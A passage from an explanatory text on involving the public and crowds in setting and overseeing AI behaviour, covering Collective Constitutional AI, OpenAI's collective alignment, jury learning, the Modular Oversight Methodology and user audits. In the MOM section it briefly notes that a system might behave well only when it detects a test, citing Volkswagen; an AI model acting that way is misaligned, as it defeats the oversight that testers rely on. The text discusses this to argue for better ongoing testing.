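The algorithm spread donations more evenly and sent more of them to poorer areas, without longer drives. Participation probably doesn't explain all of these gains. The random draw spread donations even more evenly, with a Gini index of 32. Dispatchers tended to remember the recipients they had used recently, and any program that considers the full list would avoid that. The participants' weights better explain the shift towards poorer areas, because the random draw, like the dispatchers, followed the general spread of poverty among recipients. But Lee and colleagues did not compare the algorithm with one that an engineer had designed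 alone to favour poor areas.

The results also come from a simulation. When Lee and colleagues published them, the charity had not yet used the algorithm to send out food. In practice, a volunteer might refuse a trip, or a dispatcher might pass over the top recommendation. The researchers designed the tool to show dispatchers the twelve highest-ranked recipients, with each group's average ranking, and let them make the final choice.

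### Public input into a language model's rules

A language model answers questions on almost any subject, so nobody can list the features of every case in advance. Developers commonly train these models on people's ratings of individual answers, which leaves no written rule for the public to read or dispute. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* method uses a written list of principles instead. During training, software judges which possible answers better fit principles such as "choose the response that is most respectful", and the model learns to produce answers like those.

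In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, used this method to train a model on principles from the public. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the process. Anthropic recruited about 1,000 US adults as a representative sample. The organisers screened out people who had never heard of generative AI, because pilot participants without that background had given poor data.

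Participants used Polis, a website on which people vote on one another's statements. The researchers supplied 21 starting statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing principles. Each participant had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding any. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and anything they judged irrelevant, which left 275. For example, they removed a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, because changing the model's principles would not enable it to do so.

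The researchers chose among the rest by looking for agreement across groups. Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted. Each statement's score, called its *group-aware consensus*, was the estimated probability that a member of the first group would agree with it, multiplied by the same probability for the second group. If 90 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of a group half its size support a statement, about 73 per cent of all participants support it, but its score is only 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. If 86 per cent of each group support a statement, its score is 0.74.

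The researchers counted 95 separate ideas in Anthropic's own constitution, then took the highest-scoring public statements until they had the same number, which set the cut-off score at 0.723. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. For instance, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is a kind of majority rule, since principles that most participants chose would govern everyone. The scoring method partly answers that objection, because no statement could pass unless at least 72 per cent of each group agreed, so the larger group could not outvote the smaller one. However, the method protects only groups that the software detects from voting patterns. If one participant in twenty has a disability, and these people are spread across both groups, a statement that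 all of them reject can still pass easily.

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public principles and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The two lists shared about half of their concepts. The public list emphasized objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities more, and it more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid. The public model showed less social bias than the other model in all nine categories of a standard test, including disability and race, and the two did about equally well in language and mathematics. People who talked to both found them about equally helpful and harmless. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model refused to answer.

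These differences fit the two sets of principles, but they don't show that the model followed each principle. The researchers had no direct measure of that, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that no one had investigated it yet. Participants also didn't decide how to resolve conflicts between principles, for example when an objective answer would upset the user. The researchers left those trade-offs to the model.

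OpenAI used public input to revise its *Model Spec*, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) reported pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed the models' behaviour and proposed rules. *Collective alignment* (August 2025) described a fuller process with roughly 1,000 participants living in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. All had to be able to read English.

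These participants each saw between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree. They ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their choices, without reading the Model Spec. OpenAI then had a language model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. On average, participants agreed with this ranking about 80 per cent of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

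The 80 per cent figure is weaker evidence of support than it looks. The model that did the ranking had already been trained on data about human preferences, so its rankings may have matched participants' judgments for reasons that had little to do with the Model Spec's text. OpenAI acknowledges that this training probably influenced how the model interpreted the rules.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed amendments in two ways. In the first, a language model suggested changes and tested whether they brought the Model Spec's rankings closer to those of participants. In the second, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a language model checked them against the participants' written reasons. The researcher noticed subtler points, including one about indirect signs of suicidal intent, but this approach would be hard to extend to many more people. OpenAI staff then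 reviewed the proposals, weighing them against safety policy, product plans and risks that participants had not considered, such as large-scale political manipulation.

The company adopted some changes, deferred others and rejected others for reasons of principle or feasibility. It did not ask the participants whether the amendments reflected what they meant. It said that public input was less likely to change the rules with the highest authority. This is placation on Arnstein's ladder, since participants advised and the company decided. The charity's participants had more direct influence, because their models produced the ranking that a dispatcher would see.

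*Our approach to the Model Spec* has since described collective alignment as one of the public feedback mechanisms OpenAI is investing in. Academic researchers have also looked for ways to involve people while they use a model. In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) asked researchers who use language models as assistants to keep diaries of misalignments, meaning occasions when a model's behaviour clashed with their values. Participants mostly recorded unexpected answers and breakdowns in a task or conversation, and few abstract ethical violations. Some wanted to adjust the model's behaviour, while others considered choosing not to use it a reasonable response. A survey about general principles would probably miss much of this.

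A single set of rules may also be the wrong goal. Mayer (2025), in *Infrastructuring Contestability*, proposes that communities write their own "value profiles", which users could switch on and off within limits set by human rights and law. Someone might use a scientific community's profile for a news feed and a stricter one for a family chat. The proposal is untested, and Mayer concedes that it could isolate communities from one another and burden users with too many settings. It also suits news feeds, which can differ from user to user, better than systems that divide a limited supply, such as donated food among pantries.

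### Jury learning

A forum's moderation software also has to reach one decision about each comment. Developers usually pay several people, called annotators, to label each comment as toxic or not, treat the majority's label as correct, and train a model to reproduce it. This discards the minority's labels, even if those annotators belong to the group that the comment insults.

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) kept those labels in *Jury Learning*. They used a dataset of 107,620 social media comments. Five people had rated each comment from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). When the ratings were reduced to toxic or not toxic, annotators disagreed with one another 36 per cent of the time.

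The researchers trained a model to predict how each of the 17,280 annotators would rate a new comment. The model uses the comment's text, the annotator's other ratings, and traits such as gender, race and political affiliation. A forum's owner then chooses the makeup of a 12-person jury, such as six women and six men. The software draws many juries with that makeup, averages the predicted ratings within each jury, and takes the median of those averages as the verdict. It also shows how many of the juries would have decided differently.

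This approach predicted individual opinions much better than a standard model, which makes one prediction per comment. The average error fell from 0.90 points to 0.61. For Black annotators it fell from 1.12 to 0.65, and for Asian annotators from 0.83 to 0.62. A version given only people's group memberships had an error of 0.81, so most of the improvement came from learning how individuals differ from others in their group.

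Gordon and colleagues also asked 18 moderators from Discord, Reddit and similar sites to choose juries for an imaginary platform, and analysed the choices of 16. Compared with the annotators behind the original data, these juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white members and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members. The juries changed the verdict on 14 per cent of comments. Since the platform was imaginary, we can't tell from this whether a real community would have preferred the new verdicts.

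The make-up of a jury affects the outcome, as the weights in a Borda count do. Suppose an average rating above 1 counts as toxic, and the model predicts that members of the group a comment targets will rate it 1.5 on average and everyone else 0.7. A jury with four members of the targeted group and eight others averages 0.97, so the comment stays up. Replacing one of the eight with another member of the targeted group raises the average to 1.03, which makes the comment toxic. Gordon and colleagues built a tool that finds the smallest such change that would reverse a verdict. A forum could use it to show its members how much a decision depended on who sat on the jury.

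Jury learning makes disagreement visible, but it still averages the jurors' ratings to reach a verdict. The jurors also don't deliberate. Each one is a prediction of how a person who once labelled comments for pay would rate a new comment, and that person may never learn that software is using their opinions this way. Gordon and colleagues suggest that a community could choose its jury together, which would give its members a real decision. If the forum's owner chooses alone, the method gives the owner more control without giving the annotators any.

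### When people want none of the options

In a pairwise comparison, participants must choose the better of two options even if they think both are bad. In *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, Robertson and Salehi (2020) studied this problem in San Francisco's public schools. From 2011, families could rank as many of the district's 72 elementary schools as they liked, and an algorithm assigned children to schools to satisfy those rankings as far as places allowed. The district hoped for more diverse classrooms and fairer access to good schools. By 2018 it had achieved neither, and the school board voted to redesign the system.

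Robertson and Salehi interviewed parents and read the district's policy documents. They found that researching schools took a lot of time, and that a family without a car could not realistically choose a distant school with no bus route. White, well-off parents tended to favour the same few schools. Even if every child had got into their family's first choice, the schools would have remained heavily segregated. The district's African American Parent Advisory Council wanted strong programmes in neighbourhoods with few resources, so that children would not have to leave for a good education. A family could not ask for that by ranking the existing schools.

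Arnstein saw the same difficulty in surveys about playgrounds, and better mathematics won't remove it. Robertson and Salehi still think preference elicitation can build trust when participants have fairly equal power and resources, and they cite the food charity's project in support. They also suggest asking families how much they care about things like distance and language programmes, letting them help set the order in which children get priority, and holding public discussions about the system's goals.

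The charity's participants did weigh factors in this way, and the factors came from their earlier interviews. But they were deciding only how to share out the food that donors offered. Someone who wanted the charity to find more donors, or to send money, could not express that in the algorithm. Organisers could add a "neither" button to record when people rejected both options. This would help only if someone had to read those answers and could change the options, because a Borda count always produces a winner.

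### When people change their answers

Most projects ask each participant a question only once. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked the same people the same questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Participants chose which of two patients should receive a kidney, based on facts such as the years of life each would gain and how long each had waited. Six pairs of patients appeared in every session, arranged differently each time to make them harder to recognise.

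When nearly everyone agreed on a pair, individuals almost never changed their answers. On three controversial pairs in the larger study, people departed from their usual choice 12 to 14 per cent of the time. Only 5 of the 52 participants analysed were perfectly consistent across all six pairs. Many people had dropped out of the study, and those who stayed may have been more careful than average.

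People took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice, so carelessness does not seem to explain the changes. They were also less consistent when a model of their preferences gave the two patients similar scores, which suggests that these were close calls. This is roughly the assumption behind a random utility model. In the example with recipients X and Y, the model's predicted probability that the volunteer would choose Y was 39 per cent. Such random changes matter less when many people each answer many questions and their answers are combined, but they can matter a lot when a small panel has to settle a close case.

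Some changes in participants' answers reflect a change of view rather than random variation. One researcher told Delgado and colleagues about participants in a resource allocation project who at first favoured whatever was near them. As they worked through the comparisons, they began to consider poverty and income because they realised other people might care about them. By the end, many had quite different priorities. Averaging all of their answers would give equal weight to views they had since abandoned.

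The method used to collect participants' judgments can also change the priorities they express. A manager at the food charity favoured poor areas when she wrote explicit rules, but when she compared pairs of recipients, she thought about real deliveries and favoured short drives. She chose the model based on her comparisons because she thought travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice. Another manager might have had equally good reasons to choose the model based on explicit rules.

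Organisers can respond by repeating some questions, asking in more than one way, and letting people revise their models, as Lee and colleagues did. Organisers still have to decide when to stop asking, and that decision can affect the rule. It would be sensible to tell participants when their answers will become final and when they can next change them.

### When the model misses people's reasons

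A model can predict someone's choices well and still get their reasons wrong. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the US public about how they would allocate kidneys. Ten used thresholds or other rules that a simple weighted sum can't represent. Some ignored most of the facts to simplify the decision, and some counted the points in each patient's favour. Four changed their minds during the interview, and six were unsure of some of their judgments.

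Suppose someone thinks that a patient's age should count only above 70. A weighted sum fitted to her answers will probably give a 30-year-old some advantage over a 60-year-old, which she would consider wrong. The model may still score well overall if few of the test questions compare two patients under 70. The food charity's project had a similar problem. Four of the five people who preferred their own rules did so because those rules handled the relevant factors better. A fitted model might, for example, keep adding points as an organisation grew larger.

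Lee and colleagues also tried more flexible models, neural networks and decision trees, but the weighted sums were more accurate and easier to explain. With only 40 to 150 answers from each person, a flexible model can easily learn accidental patterns. Organisers could instead ask people directly about thresholds, write those into the rule, and use pairwise comparisons only for the remaining trade-offs. Nobody in the kidney interviews tested that approach, but it would let a participant who disagreed with a rule correct it without answering another hundred questions.

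One of the charity's recipients rejected another reply, that a model doesn't need to reproduce someone's reasoning if it only makes recommendations. He chose his written rules over his fitted model, even though the rules predicted 76 per cent of his answers and the model 90 per cent. He thought a policy should come from principles and did not trust his own case-by-case answers, so he considered the rules a better statement of what he believed.

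Participants in both projects wanted people to keep a role in the decisions. Thirteen of the 20 people Keswani and colleagues interviewed thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, but 17 wanted it used cautiously and with substantial human oversight. Nearly everyone at the food charity was glad that a dispatcher would make the final choice, since a dispatcher might know something the algorithm didn't account for, such as which pantry makes peach pies.

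## Building an oversight procedure by design science

A dispatcher who checks each recommendation may catch a bad delivery, but she probably won't notice that an algorithm has underserved a neighbourhood for months. To find patterns like that, an organisation needs an oversight procedure that sets out who examines the system's output, what they look for, and what happens when they find a problem. One way to develop such a procedure is *design science*, research that builds an artefact to solve a practical problem and then evaluates it in use. The artefact can be software or a method that people follow.

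### The design-science cycle

AI developers already have many ethical principles. The European Commission's 2019 guidelines list four: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. A developer can endorse all four without changing anything, because they don't specify who should check the system or what result would show that the developer had failed.

Design science forces developers to make those choices. *A Design Science Research Methodology for Information Systems Research* (Peffers, Tuunanen and colleagues, 2007) combines seven earlier accounts of design research into six activities. The right-hand column applies them to an imaginary company that wants to catch stereotypes in software that describes photographs.

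| Activity | Example |
|---|---|
| State the problem | The company learns about stereotyping descriptions only when customers complain |
| Set objectives | Reviewers should find at least 80 of 100 known stereotypes within a week |
| Build | Staff choose photographs, write instructions and decide who will review them |
| Demonstrate | Reviewers try the procedure on one batch of photographs |
| Evaluate | Staff count how many of the 100 the reviewers found |
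| Communicate | The company publishes the procedure and its results, including what reviewers missed |

If the reviewers find only 55, the company can go back to the building stage, revise the instructions or recruit different reviewers, and test the procedure again.

A demonstration shows that people can carry out a procedure, and an evaluation shows how well it meets its objectives. Peffers and colleagues illustrate both with a database that automated a method of ranking a county's health problems, using more than 250 indicators. Several counties used the database. A manual check of the accuracy of its reports for Miami-Dade County found only minor problems, but did not show that anyone became healthier. An oversight procedure could pass a similar check and still fall short if nobody acts on its reports.

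Tools for responsible AI often get even less testing than that. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (2024) found that researchers mainly evaluated whether practitioners could use a tool easily. Only four of the publications it reviewed directly discussed effectiveness. A fairness checklist may be easy to complete but have no effect on the system that developers build.

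Design science also doesn't determine which problems deserve solving. A company could follow every step to build software that rejects job applicants faster. Herwix (2024), in *Toward a Responsible Design Science Research Ecosystem for the Digital Age*, therefore argues that design researchers should also examine the purposes and values behind an innovation. Herwix uses David Collingridge's "dilemma of control" to explain why timing makes this difficult. Early on, people can still change a technology but don't know enough about its harms, and by the time the harms are obvious, changing it is slow and expensive. This is a good reason to repeat oversight several times during a system's life, starting before it is built.

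### Society-in-the-loop

A common safeguard is to keep a *human in the loop*, an operator who supervises an automated process, corrects its errors and answers for the results. Rahwan (2017) argued in *Society-in-the-Loop* that this works when everyone shares the same goal. A pilot can supervise an autopilot because everyone on board wants the plane to land safely. The software in millions of driverless cars is different because a change that protects passengers may put pedestrians at greater risk. An engineer can supervise the cars but has no authority to decide how much risk each group should bear.

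Rahwan's formula for oversight of such systems is "SITL = HITL + Social Contract", where SITL stands for society-in-the-loop and HITL for human-in-the-loop. The social contract is an idea from Thomas Hobbes and later philosophers, who based a government's authority on the consent of the governed. Under an *algorithmic social contract*, society would have to agree on how to balance competing values, such as security and privacy, and on who benefits and who bears the burdens. People would then monitor whether the system followed those terms.

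Rahwan suggested several tools for this but no procedure that combines them. Surveys could reveal what people expect. One that Rahwan helped run had already collected more than 30 million answers to moral dilemmas about driverless cars. Voting methods could combine the answers, much as the Borda count did for the food charity. Auditors could send sample applications to a hiring system to see whether it discriminated.

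But answering a survey is very different from consenting to a contract, since respondents may never learn what terms result and can't refuse them. Rahwan also saw merit in the journalist Walter Lippmann's warning that the public can't be fully informed about every policy question, but replied that experts can supply facts without being able to dictate what a society should value.

### The Modular Oversight Methodology

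In 2024, two researchers in Cyprus proposed the Modular Oversight Methodology (MOM) as a way to put Rahwan's idea into practice. They consider true society-in-the-loop unrealistic because no developer can involve an entire society, so in their method a crowd of paid online workers stands in for it. The workers do *microtasks*, short jobs that require no special training, on platforms such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk.

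MOM is mainly for developers who build or buy black-box systems, whose inner workings they can't inspect or explain. These systems are hard to test. A tester can check a payroll program against the correct wage, but a photograph of a person has no single correct description. Software testers sometimes get around this by running related inputs and checking whether the outputs compare as they should, even when they don't know the right output for either input. For example, if two photographs differ only in the gender of the person wearing a doctor's coat, the software should give both people the same job. MOM builds on this idea by asking the crowd to judge the system's behaviour.

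Since the crowd is only a stand-in, its make-up matters. The designers manage it with a method called *diversity-in-the-loop*. The developer chooses traits that might influence how people judge the system, monitors who takes part, and changes the recruitment criteria if certain people are missing. Traits such as age, sex and race are easy to observe, while others, such as occupation, values and cultural background, take more effort to find out.

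Personal experience can matter too. Grgić-Hlača and others found in 2022 that people who had attended a bail hearing were less likely to think it fair to use a defendant's juvenile record in bail decisions. A crowd that matched the population by age and race could still include nobody who had attended a bail hearing.

The methodology is "modular" because developers can change the crowd, the rules and the technical set-up for each use. For instance, a company testing a medical system could add doctors to the crowd.

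### The five phases in a hiring system

MOM's designers give the example of a developer who is building software to choose among job candidates. The developer is considering adding another company's image tagger, which attaches descriptive words to photographs. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) reports that some image taggers systematically tag pictures of female doctors as "nurse". If a hiring system used such tags, a hospital searching for doctors could overlook qualified women. The walk-through below applies MOM's five phases to this example, using invented photographs and rules.

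In the **preparation** phase, the developer and other stakeholders, together called the overseers, agree on the system's aims, the laws that apply and the ethical norms it should respect. This agreement is MOM's algorithmic social contract. It might require that a person's gender or skin colour not change the job the tagger assigns. The overseers also choose the crowdsourcing platform, the number of workers, the budget, the diversity traits and the measures they will use. They assemble test material, such as pairs of photographs of men and women in the same hospital coat, and write the workers' instructions. Then they connect the tagger to the crowdsourcing platform.

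In the **recruitment** phase, the overseers open the task and begin paying workers. They monitor the make-up of the crowd from then until the review ends.

During **inspection**, workers look at the photographs and tags and report what seems wrong, while the overseers follow the results as they arrive. If hardly any women with hospital work experience have taken part, the overseers can change the criteria and go back to recruitment.

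The **review** phase begins when the workers have finished. The overseers analyse the scores and comments, and can again return to recruitment if these are insufficient or unrepresentative.

In the **decision** phase, the overseers judge the tagger's behaviour and write reports. They might reject the tagger, or keep it and work around the problem. Workarounds can be crude. After Google Photos labelled a picture of two Black people "gorillas" in 2015, Google eventually dealt with the problem by removing the label. If the hiring system is already in use, an operator can also override a particular result.

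The developer can run these phases before choosing a tagger, while building the hiring system, and after releasing it. Later rounds are useful because the supplier may update the tagger. Rahwan also argues for continued testing because a system might behave well only when it detects a test, as the software in some Volkswagen cars did during emissions checks. The developer should therefore include photographs that resemble real applications, not only neat pairs that look like a test.

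Both of MOM's loops lead back to recruitment rather than to preparation, when the overseers write the contract. If many workers commented that hiring software should not analyse photographs at all, the overseers could act on this in the decision phase, but the procedure would give the workers no opportunity to renegotiate the terms. In Rahwan's formula, society agrees on the contract, whereas MOM's crowd checks whether the system obeys a contract that the overseers have written. A loop from review to preparation would bring MOM closer to Rahwan's formula, especially if job applicants helped to rewrite the terms.

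The loops could also let a developer repeat the test until it goes well. Suppose workers would expose a serious fault in 70 per cent of rounds. A developer who stops after the first round in which nobody reports it has a 66 per cent chance (1 − 0.7³) of getting such a round within three attempts. MOM allows new rounds only when the results are insufficient or unrepresentative, but the overseers decide whether they are. The overseers could prevent this by fixing the number of rounds in advance and publishing the results of every round.

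### How many workers it takes to notice a harm

Managing diversity can greatly reduce the number of workers a developer needs. Suppose a group makes up 10 per cent of the crowd, 20 per cent of its members would notice a certain harmful tag, and nobody else would. The chance that a randomly chosen worker reports the harm is then 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. If the workers judge independently, the chance that at least one of *n* workers reports it is:

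1 − (1 − 0.02)ⁿ

The developer needs 149 workers for this to reach 95 per cent. If every worker comes from the affected group, the chance per worker rises to 0.2, and 14 workers are enough. If the group makes up only 1 per cent of the crowd, the developer would need 1,497 randomly chosen workers, but still only 14 from the group.

Recruiting from the affected group also makes the reports harder to dismiss. On average, about three of the 149 random workers, or 2 per cent, would report the harm. An overseer who looked only at tags that at least a tenth of the crowd objected to would miss this tag. About three of the 14 workers from the affected group would also report the harm, but they would make up 20 per cent of those recruited.

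However, the developer has to know which group to recruit. MOM's designers accept that nobody can list every relevant trait, and that crowdsourcing platforms may have few workers from some groups or no record of traits such as social class. A mixed crowd is still useful for finding harms that nobody expected. The developer could spend part of the budget on groups likely to suffer harm and the rest on a broad sample.

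### What a paid crowd overlooks

The calculation assumes that a certain share of workers will recognise a stereotype and report it. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, give reasons to be cautious about this assumption. They had a language model play characters of different races, gender identities and political views, and choose between two actions in everyday situations. They collected cases in which the choices differed between groups, then showed 500 paid US workers pairs of these cases and asked which one in each pair should get priority for a bias review.

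Workers who judged the same pair chose the same case only 52.9 per cent of the time, barely above the 50 per cent expected by chance. But when the researchers combined the 8,010 choices, 36 of the 306 cases received clearly higher priority and 34 clearly lower priority, far more than random choices would have produced. Workers gave more weight to high-stakes situations and to cases in which every character from one group made the same choice. A developer who looked only at the size of the difference between groups would have missed some of these concerns.

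But workers often considered whether a group's behaviour seemed realistic, and some relied on their own stereotypes to decide. In one case, male characters called caregivers more often than female characters did. A worker doubted the numbers because "Women are more attentive to children's needs for sure". Cases about gender identity received the lowest priority overall. In one, every non-binary character made a name tag instead of taking a printed one, and the workers' choices ranked this case 276th out of 306. A worker who expects nurses to be women might similarly see nothing wrong with a tagger that calls a female doctor a nurse.

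The researchers had told workers that every case contained a statistically significant difference, so the study measured how workers set priorities, not whether they could find problems unaided. MOM's workers would have to notice the problem first. If only 10 per cent of the affected group reported the harmful tag in the earlier example, the developer would need 29 workers from that group, or 299 chosen at random. Alexander and colleagues recommend deliberately including the communities that the cases portray and preserving disagreements alongside the overall ranking.

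Crowd workers also usually aren't the system's users. A worker who spends a minute looking at tags won't lose a job because of them, and may not know how recruiters would use them. An earlier 2023 outline of MOM included three groups: specialists, members of the public with no stake in the system, and people related to it or affected by it. The 2024 version lets developers recruit affected people but doesn't require it, so a company could meet its own diversity criteria without asking any recent job applicants.

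The company also keeps the final decision, so this is consultation on Arnstein's ladder. MOM's designers expect some companies to resist sharing information about their systems, or to do only as much as the law requires. The methodology has no sanction for a company that ignores a report.

One advantage of MOM is that a crowd is quick to assemble and cheap enough to use before a company commits to a component. Alexander and colleagues paid each worker $3 for 10 or 20 comparisons, so 149 workers would cost $447 before platform fees. Amsterdam spent far more on Smart Check before abandoning it. A developer who wants to find faults might well get good value from the crowd, even though the workers have no power over the result.

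Nobody knows yet how often this would happen. MOM's designers present it as a conceptual framework and say they have not investigated whether it reduces bias or works at scale. In the design-science cycle, they have stated a problem, set objectives and designed a method. The hiring example illustrates how someone could use the method, but they don't report running it on a real tagger.

### KeepA(n)I

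The grant that supported work on MOM also funded KeepA(n)I, a platform for finding social stereotypes in image taggers. The Open University of Cyprus reported when the project ended that the team had shown a prototype to stakeholders in July 2024. Christoforou, Nicolaou and colleagues (2025) describe the platform in *KeepA(n)I* and discuss a use case involving several kinds of stakeholders.

Someone using KeepA(n)I can ask a crowd descriptive questions about which stereotypes appear in the tagger's behaviour, and normative questions about whether that particular crowd considers the behaviour a problem in the intended setting. This distinction could help with the difficulty Alexander and colleagues found. A worker may believe that most nurses are women and still object when hiring software uses a woman's photograph to guess that she is a nurse. If the user asked only whether the tag seemed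 realistic, the worker's answer would not record that objection.

Members of the team have also looked for stereotypes in crowdworkers' own responses. In *A Crowdsourcing Approach for Identifying Potential Stereotypes in the Collected Data*, Christoforou, Orphanou and colleagues (2024) asked workers to describe people in photographs by answering fixed questions and by writing tags in their own words. They used both to assess whether a tag matched stereotypical beliefs about gender, age or body weight. An overseer could use a similar check to see whether some workers' responses reflect the stereotypes they are supposed to find.

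The 2025 use case shows how an organisation could use the platform. To evaluate the platform, researchers would need to test whether people find more harmful tags with KeepA(n)I than without it, and whether developers then correct those tags.

### Two other ways to set the values

In *value sensitive design*, which Batya Friedman and others have developed since the 1990s, designers investigate people's values as part of the design work. They identify who a technology could affect, study what those people care about, and examine how technical features support or hinder those values. They include "indirect stakeholders", who are affected by a technology without using it. In 2006, for example, Friedman and others published a study of a camera that sent live images of a public plaza to an office overlooking it. They considered the office workers who would enjoy the view, and also surveyed 750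 people walking through the plaza.

In hiring, value sensitive design would mean talking to job applicants before choosing an image tagger. The developer might learn that applicants object to any analysis of their photographs. In MOM, that objection would come too late to change the contract. But applicants would not necessarily get a vote, because designers still decide whom to interview, how to interpret the answers, and what to do when applicants and employers disagree.

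*Contestable AI by design*, a 2022 framework by Kars Alfrink and others, assumes that people will continue to disagree. It recommends explanations, channels for requesting human review, and tools that let outsiders scrutinise a system. It also recommends bringing conflicting views into development and continuing to monitor the system after release. In the hiring example, an applicant could challenge the tag on her photograph, and a pattern of similar challenges could lead the company to reconsider the tagger. Because the values remain open to dispute, this approach suits a contested system better than a contract fixed at the start. However, a challenge is worth little unless someone has a duty to answer it, which appeal rights have to establish.

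These approaches are supported by different kinds of evidence. Researchers have used value sensitive design in many projects and studied how people responded to particular technologies, including the plaza camera. A good result in one project doesn't show that the method caused it, since a careful team might have done equally well with another method. Alfrink and others derived their framework from existing research. They later showed 17 Amsterdam civil servants a concept for camera cars that residents could contest, and interviewed them about it. Those interviews could reveal obstacles inside a city government, but not whether residents would get corrections from a working system.

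A developer could combine the three approaches, using value sensitive design to write the contract with applicants, MOM to look for breaches of it, and contestable AI by design to let applicants challenge both the results and the contract. This would cost more, and nobody has tested whether it would produce a fairer hiring system.

### What an adequate evaluation would look like

Researchers could start evaluating MOM with known faults. Suppose an independent team prepares 1,000 tagged photographs, 100 of which have tags that contain stereotypes. People from the groups portrayed have agreed in advance which tags are harmful. The team counts how many of the 100 the crowd finds and how many of the other 900 the crowd flags by mistake. If the crowd finds 80 of the harmful tags but also flags 90 acceptable ones, more than half of its 170 reports are false alarms. A company might still accept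 that, because a person can review 170 photographs much faster than 1,000.

The team should give the same photographs and the same budget to several kinds of reviewers: a random crowd, a crowd managed for diversity, recent job applicants, and specialists. Comparing the two crowds would show whether diversity-in-the-loop improves detection, and comparing them with the applicants would show what paid strangers miss. The overlap between the groups' findings matters as well as the totals, because a crowd that finds fewer stereotypes than the specialists may still be worth paying for. If specialists find 70 of the 100 stereotypes and the crowd finds 40, including 25 that the specialists missed, the two groups together find 95.

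Tests with known faults can't show whether MOM uncovers harms that the developer did not anticipate, which is one of its main purposes. To test that, the reviewers would need to examine an unaltered tagger. A separate panel of applicants could then judge their reports without knowing which reviewers had written them. The panel might disagree about what counts as harmful, so the team should publish how the panel was divided along with the majority's verdict.

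Next, the team should record which reports led the developer to make a change, how long the change took, and the reasons the developer gave for rejecting the others. It should then test the corrected tagger on new photographs, since a correction can create a different bias, as it did in Amsterdam's welfare model. Finally, it should check whether the hiring system treats applicants more fairly, for instance by comparing who gets interviews with and without the oversight procedure.

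Before the first round, the developer should state how many harmful tags would be enough to reject the tagger and file that number with someone outside the company, because a developer who chooses the number after seeing the results can make almost any tagger pass.

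## Having users audit a system

In a *user audit*, users search systematically for harmful behaviour in a system and have more say over where to look than a crowd paid to review it. A developer who pays a crowd to review an image tagger, for example, also chooses the photographs, so the crowd can find only the faults that those photographs reveal. Some user audits have no organiser and begin when people share what they have noticed about a system they already use. In others, researchers or companies recruit the auditors and give them tools.

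### Why users find what specialists miss

In 2020 the researcher Colin Madland posted a picture on Twitter to show that Zoom had failed to recognise a Black colleague's face and erased him from a video call. Twitter automatically cropped the picture to show only Madland, who is white. When he posted about that too, other users started testing the cropping software with pictures of their own. They built on one another's results, and some posted evidence against the suspected bias. Twitter said it had tested the software for bias before introducing it.

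*Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) examines this episode and three others. In one, small-business owners investigated whether Yelp's review filter was biased against businesses that did not advertise with Yelp. Users did not need to understand the algorithm to take part. Someone noticed a problem, others heard about it, and together they proposed and tested explanations. In the best case, the company then fixed the problem.

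Specialists can miss such faults because they usually test a system outside its everyday use. People may use it in ways the testers did not expect, and the testers may lack the background to see why a result is harmful. Shen and colleagues mention a team that spent many months looking for gender and racial bias in image-captioning software. After the launch, the team learned that it was labelling mosques and synagogues as churches, which a Muslim or Jewish user would probably notice at once.

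These cases show that users can find faults specialists missed, but not how often they do. The researchers picked episodes in which users had already found something and drawn attention to it. Chance can also produce convincing examples. Suppose a cropping program picks one of two faces at random, and 1,000 users each test it on five pictures, each showing a white person and a Black person. About 31 users (1,000 × ½⁵) will see it choose the white face every time. If only those 31 post their results, the program will look badly biased. An organised audit should therefore record every test, including those that found nothing.

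### How people search

In *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022) studied how 23 people looked for harmful results. In one-hour interviews, participants searched Google Images while thinking aloud. They then kept diaries for 14 days, and some joined workshops to discuss what the group had found. The researchers recruited first from marginalised groups and then filled gaps in the sample.

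Participants took many of their ideas from their own lives. One searched for "maid" because she remembered the film *The Help*, in which the maids are Black women. Another tried "gamer" after conversations with a partner about how few women play video games. Others noticed patterns on the screen, such as Facebook suggesting the reaction "beautiful" only on stories that featured a woman, a feminine figure or a pet.

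In the diaries, 22 people submitted 160 reports. They came across 74 of the problems during ordinary use and found the other 86 by searching for them. Only 77 reports described a problem as both harmful and caused by an algorithm. The researchers had encouraged people to submit cases they were unsure about, so the share of other reports isn't an error rate, but a developer who received all 160 would need to do a lot of sorting.

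People also disagreed about what they saw. After searching for "beautiful woman", one participant thought every race was represented, while another saw nobody with a different skin tone. Some thought search results should match the real population, so a page of white male professors would be fair if most professors were white men. Others replied that the real figures may result from discrimination.

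Working in groups helped people notice what a report lacked. One workshop discussed a report that YouTube kept recommending videos aimed at male game developers. Participants asked whether the user had personalised advertising switched on and what they had searched for before. DeVos and colleagues consider such discussion invaluable, though their evidence is what people said in four workshops rather than a count of correct findings.

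### Who rates a biased result as harmful

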